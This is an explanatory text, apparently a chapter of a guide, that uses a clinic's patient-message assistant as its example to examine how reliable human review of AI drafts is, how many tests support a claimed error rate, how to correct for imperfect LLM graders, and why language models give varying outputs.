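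Deference to machines may not be the whole explanation. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, ten junior doctors had three minutes to edit summaries of hospital stays written by either a physician or a language model. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, they changed less of the AI's drafts, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in those drafts. The junior doctors did not know which summaries the model had written, so deference to machines cannot explain why they changed less. More probably, fluent writing gave them less reason to stop and check.

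Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person and an AI system can catch more together than either would alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose the assistant misreads 2% of urgent messages and the receptionist misreads 30%, for unrelated reasons. They would then both misread only 0.6% of those messages.

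Experiments do not consistently show that people and AI do better together than either does alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems in which people working with an AI agent outperformed the agent alone, but also a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

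The speech-recognition result is encouraging, but it comes from notes with many errors, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The clinic's most dangerous draft contains an omission, since it offers an appointment next Thursday without mentioning the chest pain.

### What a check needs in order to count

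*From authoring to editing*, an article about AI-drafted medical notes, argues that human review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens, and finds that the published evidence on these notes addresses neither condition. Research on drafted replies to patients has a similar gap. Clinicians nearly always edit such drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, and researchers often measure how much of the text they change. That measure can miss dangerous errors, because a reviewer can shorten a draft considerably without removing the one sentence that could cause harm.

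The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one attempt to order pizza, the agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. The clinic's receptionist can compare each draft with the patient's own message. If a later version of the software replaced the message with an AI summary that left out the chest pain, the receptionist would have no way to notice the omission.

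Competence here means knowledge of the subject, not of AI. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, and the doctors' 20-hour course did not protect them either. The clinic should therefore teach its receptionist the warning signs of a heart attack or stroke before it explains how language models work.

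Checking takes time. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The clinic's 500,000 messages a year come to about 1,370 a day. One receptionist in an eight-hour shift would have 21 seconds for each, including correcting and sending the draft. Spending a minute on each would take 23 hours a day, the work of about three full-time staff. The developer can reduce the load by not drafting replies that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts an AI system prepared for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

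The receptionist must have the authority to reject a draft and pass the message to a nurse without asking anyone. This authority is of little use if the practice manager judges receptionists by how many replies they send per hour.

Errors also have to be frequent enough to keep people alert. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues. In their experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

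This is the hardest condition for the clinic to meet. In the experiments with programmers, doctors and radiologists, between a quarter and two thirds of the outputs that people checked were wrong. Without a filter, the clinic's assistant produces 20 dangerous drafts a year, or one in every 25,000 drafts. With a filter that fails independently of the assistant, the receptionist would see one dangerous draft every five years. A better filter gives the receptionist less practice at catching errors, so the developer cannot improve the filter and assume that the receptionist will remain as reliable as before.

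### What the miss rate does to the clinic's figures

The table shows the clinic's serious harms per year recalculated for three miss rates, with all other figures unchanged. The limit is 0.01.

| Design | Receptionist misses 10% | Misses 30% | Misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter; the assistant misses 2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| The filter misses 1%, independently of the assistant | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
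| The filter misses 10% of the messages that the assistant misses | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| The filter misses 1% and the assistant is always wrong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Even a very good receptionist would not bring the designs that already failed within the limit. If the filter misses 10% of the messages that the assistant misses, the receptionist could miss at most 5% of the dangerous drafts for the design to stay within the limit. With an independent filter, the receptionist could miss up to 50%. The programmers' 61% would put that design over the limit, and so would the 54.5% error rate of even the most experienced radiologists when they rated mammograms after a wrong suggestion.

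These rates do not transfer directly to the receptionist. Noticing the words "chest pain" beside an offer of an appointment next Thursday is easier than finding a defect in unfamiliar code. But the messages that get past both the filter and the assistant will tend to be vague, and the receptionist sees them far less often than participants in any of the experiments saw errors. The assumed 30% could therefore be too high or too low, and without testing, the developer has no good reason to prefer it to 60%.

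### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Human review that works at first can weaken as the volume of outputs grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get human approval without a written comment.

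*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that showed traces of AI use than of other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests in open-source projects by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

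At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would probably have reverted more changes if reviewers had let through many that immediately broke the product. But developers revert a change only when someone notices a defect, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Defects that quietly produce wrong results therefore do not affect the revert rate until someone finds them. The number of bug fixes per developer grew faster than the number of changes overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but the data could not show whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones.

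A steady revert rate also cannot show what share of errors reviewers miss, because that depends on the total number of errors. If reviewers miss 30% of 100 defective changes, 30 get through, the same number as when AI halves the defective changes to 50 but tired reviewers miss 60% of them. The clinic would make the same mistake if it judged the receptionist by the number of complaints, because a patient who receives a dangerous reply and goes to hospital anyway may never tell the clinic.

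### Planting known errors

The direct way to measure a human check is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The developer takes old messages that clinicians labelled urgent but both the filter and the assistant misread, and changes any details that could identify a patient. It then adds each message, with the assistant's wrong draft, to the receptionist's queue at a random time. The software stops these drafts from going out and records whether the receptionist tried to send each one, corrected it or escalated it. Staff know that the clinic runs such tests but not which messages are tests.

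miss rate = planted errors that the reviewer approves ÷ all planted errors

If the receptionist approves 60 of 200 planted drafts, the measured miss rate is 30%. The developer should also count how many routine messages the receptionist unnecessarily sends to the nurse, since a receptionist who escalated everything would have a miss rate of zero.

The measured miss rate depends on which errors the developer plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, it was 25% on the easiest task and 92% on the hardest. This is another reason to plant the assistant's real mistakes rather than invented ones.

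Planting errors also changes the behaviour being measured. With 200 planted errors a year and 20 real ones, the receptionist sees a dangerous draft about once in 2,300 messages instead of once in 25,000, and is probably more alert. The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have become better at checking, or just learned to expect hidden defects. Either way, a clinic that tests its receptionist for a month and then stops cannot assume that the measured rate will last. If it keeps planting errors, the test becomes part of the barrier, but it takes some time that staff would otherwise spend on real patients.

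### Do the remedies work?

Confidence displays have the best evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained a deliberate error in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded traffic light with a confidence rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. Because the trial tested the two cues together, it cannot show which one helped.

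A display of this type can fail together with the assistant and show a green light beside a dangerous draft. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs with one planted bug each. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. In all five runs on a program that calculated interest rates by the wrong method, the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the program correct. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%.

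Redesigning the screen has helped less. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that a model's reasoning helped physicians find and correct its errors. NYU Langone now links every fact in an AI summary to its source, which should make invented facts easier to catch, but the links cannot reveal a symptom that the summary omits.

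Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. The clinic's software could hide each draft until the receptionist has marked the message "routine" or "urgent", and ask for a short reason if the draft disagrees. The receptionist would then form a judgement before a fluent reply could influence it. Marking messages at three seconds each would take a little over an hour a day. Dissanayake and colleagues discuss such "cognitive forcing functions" but did not test one, so the clinic would have to test the extra step by planting errors with and without it. Asking for a reason only after the draft has appeared seems less promising, because staff can get used to typing the same few words.

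A second human reader would help most if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated. Two receptionists who each miss 30% would then together miss 9%. Even then, the design with overlapping filter failures would lead to 0.018 serious harms a year, which is over the limit. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because vague wording misleads both readers and each may rely on the other.

Sampling audits, in which an expert re-examines some of the outputs after staff have approved them, can show what kinds of error occur. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked a sample of 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes (4.7%) for omissions, invented content and other errors, and judged how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Such audits work for fairly common errors. Without a filter, about six dangerous replies a year get past the clinic's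 receptionist. Someone auditing a random 4.7% of replies would read about 23,500 a year and find a dangerous one about once every three and a half years. The clinic would learn more by reading the replies it had sent to patients who later needed emergency care.

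## How much testing supports a claimed error rate?

If an AI system passes n tests without an error, its developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 tests with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The clinic's developer needs this evidence because the assistant fails the assume-failure test for urgent messages, so the safety case depends partly on how often the assistant errs. But even 3,000 tests without an error are weak evidence if the test messages are easier than real ones or the grading is unreliable.

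### What the number measures

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. "The assistant is 98% reliable" has none of these. A usable claim would be that this version of the assistant treats at most 2% of urgent messages from this clinic's patients as routine. The evidence would be the judgments of two clinicians who read its drafts for a stated number of messages.

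The definition of failure should cover any draft that is unsafe to act on. Graders who only check whether a draft mentions the symptom will pass one that reads "Sorry to hear about your chest. How about next Thursday?" In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a measured failure rate always depends on the scoring rule and on how testers choose the inputs, as well as on the model. A stricter rule can raise the rate while the model stays the same, so the developer should write the rule down before anyone sees the drafts.

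Pan and colleagues count a case as a success when the system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. The clinic can also treat these messages as successes, but it should count them separately, for the same reason it should count the filter's false alarms.

Each hazard also needs its own error rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

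The developer must also decide what to divide the errors by. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends counting failures per unit of time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand for one that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Urgent messages are demands in this sense, so the developer should divide by the number of urgent messages rather than the total number of messages.

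### Why 149 clean tests support a rate below 2%

Suppose the assistant errs on a share *p* of urgent messages. It handles any one message correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent messages in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2% and *n* is 149, this comes to 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. An assistant with an error rate of 2% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 149 tests. In general, a clean result supports a rate below *p* with 95% confidence when:

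(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The number of tests needed is therefore about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, *n* clean tests support the claim that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Rule of three |
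|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

In a whole safety case, confidence is the probability that a claim is true. Here, the 95% describes only the test, which would wrongly pass an assistant with a 2% error rate at most one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

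The smallest possible test is hard to pass because it allows no errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, well within the 2% claim, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 messages without an error. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 86%. The clinic's assistant, which errs on exactly 2% of urgent messages, could support a claim of "below 2%" only by luck. A developer should either claim a rate well above the system's true rate or plan a larger test that allows for some errors.

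### When some tests fail

A developer can still support the claim after a failure, but needs more tests. The upper limit on the error rate is the rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring. To support a rate below 2%, the assistant needs 149 tests with no failures, 236 with one, 313 with two or 386 with three.

If the clinic's developer tests the assistant on 1,000 urgent messages and finds 20 errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 2.9%. The harm calculation should use this figure instead of 2%. If the filter fails independently of the assistant, expected harm then rises from 0.006 to about 0.009 a year, just within the limit of 0.01. This leaves no room for uncertainty about the filter, the receptionist or the share of delays that do serious harm.

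The developer has to fix the number of tests in advance and report every failure. Suppose an assistant with a 2% error rate fails its 149-message test, and the developer keeps testing it on new sets of 149 messages until it gets through one without errors. It has only a 4.9% chance of doing so on any given set, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 sets.

When the developer repairs the assistant after a failure, the earlier test results describe the old version. Most models of software reliability assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini object that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that for a safety-critical system the possible damage has no upper bound. They think the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. At the clinic, rewriting the assistant's instructions to fix one misread message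 could cause it to misread others. The developer therefore needs to test it on a fresh set of messages, since passing the ones used to make the repair is little evidence that it reads others correctly.

### Related tests count for less

The calculation assumes that each test is independent of the others. Developers often break this assumption by asking a language model to reword a small number of messages many times. If the assistant recognises a heart attack in one version of a message, it will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tests:

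effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each original message. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. A developer who rewords 100 messages 30 times each has 3,000 tests. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 100 independent tests, so finding no errors supports an error rate below 3%, not 0.1%. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 194, and the upper limit is about 1.5%. Running the same message repeatedly has a similar weakness, because it measures how much the assistant's responses vary between runs, not how it handles other messages.

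Ignoring such links between events can make noise look like a trend. Pan and colleagues examined 224 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode on public roads in California. The rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from zero. Hong, Lim and Bae argue in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) that such uncertainty matters more now that organisations use test scores to decide whether a model meets a required standard.

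At the clinic, messages from the same patient are related, and so are messages that the same nurse invented. The developer should count patients or original messages when working out the sample size, and treat the variations as extra tests that don't add to it.

### Choosing the wrong test messages

An accurate measurement on the wrong messages can mislead more than a rough one on the right messages. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 urgent messages a year are vague, and that all 20 of the assistant's errors are among them. The assistant then misreads 20% of vague messages and none of the plain ones. Its measured error rate depends entirely on the mixture:

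| Test messages | Share that are vague | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages that name the symptom plainly | 0% | 0% |
| Urgent messages as patients send them | 10% | 2% |
| Equal numbers of plain and vague urgent messages | 50% | 10% |
| Urgent messages that get past the filter | 100% | 20% |

The last row applies once the clinic installs its filter. The filter misses ten urgent messages a year, and if all ten are vague, the assistant misreads two of them. This is the design with overlapping failures, and it leads to 0.06 serious harms a year. A developer who used the 2% rate would expect only 0.006. The assistant hasn't changed, but it misreads a larger share of the urgent messages it receives because the filter has already removed the easy ones.

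Among the vague messages, the two programs fail independently, because the filter misses a tenth of them whether or not the assistant misreads them. Their failures are correlated in the full set only because both programs fail more often on vague messages.

Real messages are the best source of tests, but a fair sample is slow to collect. If the developer uses old messages that staff marked as urgent, the test set will leave out any urgent messages that staff overlooked, which are probably the vaguest. To include these, clinicians need to read a random sample of all messages. Since one in 500 is urgent, they would have to read about 74,500 to find 149 urgent ones, which would take about 207 hours at ten seconds each.

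The clinic can save time by including extra vague messages in the test set and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. If vague messages make up half the test set but a tenth of real urgent messages, the developer measures the error rate for each group separately and weights it by the group's real share. With error rates of 20% on vague messages and 0% on the others, the overall rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0% = 2%. This requires a reasonable estimate of what share of urgent messages are vague.

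*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have a larger margin of error because the test questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's tests of 22 language models, some pairs differed clearly on the fixed questions, but evaluators could not conclude that they differed on the wider population. The clinic needs to know its system's accuracy on the wider population, because next year's patients will not send the same messages that were tested.

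The result is also specific to the setting where the system was tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. A clinic for older patients may therefore learn very little from a result obtained at a clinic for university students. Public benchmarks differ from both clinics even more than the clinics differ from each other. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. This suits a clinic better than using a ready-made benchmark that may not apply to it.

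### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading thousands of drafts is expensive, so developers often have another language model grade them. Suppose an improved assistant errs on 0.1% of urgent messages, and the grader flags 95% of wrong drafts (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of correct ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct drafts. The measured error rate is therefore about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and most of the flagged drafts are correct.

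Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978. In terms of error rates, it is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this example, (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) gives 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true error rate. A grader's mistakes can also make the measured error rate too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It makes a model look worse than it is if the model's true accuracy is above 75%, and better if it is below.

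The correction works well in theory, but the developer has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from drafts that people have also graded. When errors are rare, a tiny mistake in the specificity can make the corrected error rate badly wrong. If the true specificity is 98.9% and the developer assumes 99%, the corrected error rate is about 0.2%, twice the true rate. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the result is slightly below zero, which the developer would probably report as no errors.

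In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. They use a small set of human-graded outputs to measure the grader's accuracy and a large set of machine-graded outputs to measure the model's error rate. The model passes only if its reported error rate is far enough below the threshold to allow for uncertainty in both measurements. They show that this test can pass an acceptable model more often than human grading of the small set alone, provided the grader is accurate enough.

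Automatic grading with a statistical correction is useful for checking a claimed error rate of 10% but nearly useless for checking one of 0.1%. With the clinic's grader and a threshold of 0.1%, Feng and colleagues' formula implies that even a flawless assistant would need about 30,000 human-graded correct drafts to have an even chance of passing, however many drafts the machine graded. If people did all the grading, 2,995 correct drafts would be enough.

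When errors are rare, the clinic could instead use the grader as a screen. Clinicians would read the 1,094 drafts it flagged out of 100,000 and find 95 real errors. Dividing 95 by the grader's sensitivity of 95% gives the true total of 100. This estimate is much more stable. If the sensitivity were really 90%, clinicians would find 90 errors and estimate a total of about 95, which is only slightly too low.

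Screening fails badly if the grader overlooks the same vague messages as the assistant. If the grader flagged only obvious mistakes and the assistant made only subtle ones, clinicians would find no errors and wrongly conclude that there were none. The developer has to measure the grader's sensitivity on the assistant's own mistakes, and have clinicians read a random sample of the drafts that the grader passed.

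A grader that works for one model may not work for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on two language models' answers to biology questions. The quantity that the correction divides by, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one grader on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. A grader that guessed at random would score 0. Correcting one model's results with grader measurements from another can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. The clinic's developer should therefore check the grader again whenever the assistant's model changes.

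*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, gives similar advice. It calls for checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. At the clinic, the easy thing to score would be whether the date is right.

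### Failures too rare to test for

Testing becomes impractical when the tolerated error rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that, at that rate, one copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

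Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

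These results concern far stricter limits than most low-stakes systems need. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that partly fits the clinic. If a system receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly, testers can run years' worth of inputs in days. The assistant could draft replies to a year's 1,000 urgent messages in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For the clinic, the hard part is finding enough real urgent messages and enough clinicians to judge the replies.

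The clinic's limit of 0.01 serious harms a year allows about one dangerous draft to reach the receptionist every three years, since 30% get past the receptionist and a tenth of those do serious harm. The developer can test for this in three ways:

| What the developer tests | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Suitable messages a year | Years of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
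| The filter and assistant together, on urgent messages | 1 in 3,000 | 8,986 | 1,000 | 9 |
| The filter, on messages that the assistant misreads | 1 in 60 | 179 | 20 | 9 |
| The assistant, on urgent messages that the filter misses | 1 in 30 | 89 | 10 | 9 |

The number of tests needed falls from thousands to dozens, but suitable messages become rarer in the same proportion. By the rule of three, ruling out an event that happens once in three years takes about nine years without such an event, whichever part the developer tests. The last two rows even assume that the developer already knows exactly how many messages the other program gets wrong.

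Testing the filter and the assistant separately would take far fewer messages if the developer could multiply their failure rates. That requires the failures to be independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence when the joint failure rate has to be extremely low. It is more practical to pool messages from several clinics. Nine could supply enough in a year, provided that their patients write in similar ways and all nine use the same version. Collecting direct evidence about harm would take much longer, because showing that the rate of serious injury is within the limit of 0.01 a year requires 300 clinic-years without one.

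Clean tests also become less informative as failures become rarer. Kaur compares two possible failure rates for a model, 0.1% and 0.05%. If both seemed equally likely at first, 520 clean tests would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. If the higher rate were below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 and the other were half that, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

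### Getting more from fewer tests

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with other reasons to trust a system. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the developer to state a probability for every possible error rate, and few developers could defend so much detail. In the conservative version, the developer makes only one or two statements that they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

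Suppose the developer wants to claim an error rate of at most 0.1%, and design evidence gives a probability θ that the rate is at most 0.01%. The least favourable assumption puts the rest of the probability just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but failures are hardest to detect. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

θ × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

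If θ is 90%, the developer needs 830 clean tests to reach a 95% probability that the claim is true. If θ is 50%, the developer needs 3,270, slightly more than the 2,995 needed by the ordinary method, which does not give a probability that the claim is true. The tests add nothing if the developer's only starting belief is about the 0.1% claim itself, because all the probability could then lie just above and just below 0.1%, and testing cannot distinguish error rates that close together.

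The method is therefore only a partial answer, because it helps most when a developer already has strong evidence from the design, for example because an engineer has checked the rules of a short program line by line. A clinic that rents a language model has little reason to be 90% sure, before testing, that the model misreads fewer than one urgent message in 10,000.

Another way to use fewer tests is to concentrate on the inputs where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this idea to language models that answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, using templates to generate many variants of school mathematics problems. The method relies on patterns in the failures, so it may work less well when a model fails on different problems each time. Even a near-perfect score may not be enough. The paper gives the example of GPT-5.2-Thinking, whose 99.9441%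 score on OpenAI's internal safety tests corresponds to over 500 violations per million queries.

Such concentration could greatly reduce the testing needed for the clinic's assistant. If errors occurred only in vague messages, which make up a tenth of urgent ones, the developer could show an overall error rate below 2% by showing a rate below 20% among vague messages. That would take 14 tests without an error instead of 149. But the saving depends on the assistant never misreading a plain message, and the developer would have to test plain messages to know that.

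Deliberately difficult tests can be even more efficient. Kaur gives an illustrative procedure that makes a dangerous model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. One clean result from it is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts when comparing error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A procedure that made safe and dangerous models fail equally often would not help tell them apart, however often it succeeded. These tests help a reviewer decide whether the assistant is dangerous, but they do not measure its error rate in use, so the clinic still needs a representative sample for the harm calculation.

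Testers can also forecast rare failures by extrapolation. They first estimate the probability of a wrong draft for each message in a sample. A few hundred messages can be enough to show how quickly these probabilities rise towards the worst cases. The testers then fit a curve to the highest probabilities and extend it to estimate the worst that might turn up among a million messages. Running each message only once would record just a pass or a fail, so a message that the assistant misreads once in 1,000 attempts would almost always look safe.

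A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate failures that no test has yet produced. But it assumes that the worst messages in a million are more extreme versions of the worst in a few hundred. It would miss a new kind of message, such as one from a patient who describes a stroke in a dialect missing from the sample. The developer therefore has good reason to delay release if the forecast shows frequent failures, but much weaker evidence that the system is safe if it shows almost none.

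## Why does the same input give different outputs, and does it matter?

A language model can answer the same message differently each time because its software picks words partly at random and the computers running it round numbers differently from run to run. This variation is at worst a nuisance if every possible answer is harmless. It matters to a low-stakes claim if some answers are dangerous, because a developer who tests each message once may see only the safe ones.

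### Repeatability and reproducibility

An AI system is repeatable if it gives the same result when someone runs the same input again under the same conditions, for example when a patient at the clinic sends the same message twice. It is reproducible if the result stays the same when conditions change, for example when the system moves to another server or when two patients describe the same symptom in different words.

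In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) measured how much GPT-4's answers varied when a prompt was repeated and when it was reworded. In September 2023, they had GPT-4 sort 391 simulated disaster patients into four levels of urgency, using nine differently worded prompts and running each combination of patient and prompt ten times. GPT-4 gave the same level in all ten runs for 49% of the combinations. Only 27 of the 391 patients got the same level in every run of every prompt. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt.

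The method came from factories, where engineers use it to check measuring instruments. Guidelines in that field accept an instrument for "low-risk situations" if it causes between 10% and 30% of the total variation in the measurements. GPT-4 caused a little under 20%, within that range, yet it rated the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were 19% of the time. The range describes how noisy an instrument is, so a developer cannot use it to show that a wrong reading does no harm.

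Consistent answers are not necessarily correct. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three older models on 608 written medical cases, 100 times with each of five prompts. Neither repeatability (consistency across runs of the same prompt) nor reproducibility (consistency across prompts) correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The meaning of the answers varied least between prompts for the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B.

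### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

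The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store most values with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model performs a vast number of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the later text builds on that choice.

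Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model writes text, the order of additions varies because of how the server groups requests. The server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the software groups its additions differently for batches of different sizes. The draft produced for a patient's message can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had believed that the order varies because thousands of small processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but during text generation a graphics processor that repeats the same calculation on the same data gets exactly the same result.

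Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are true, so an exact text comparison would count a difference that doesn't matter to readers.

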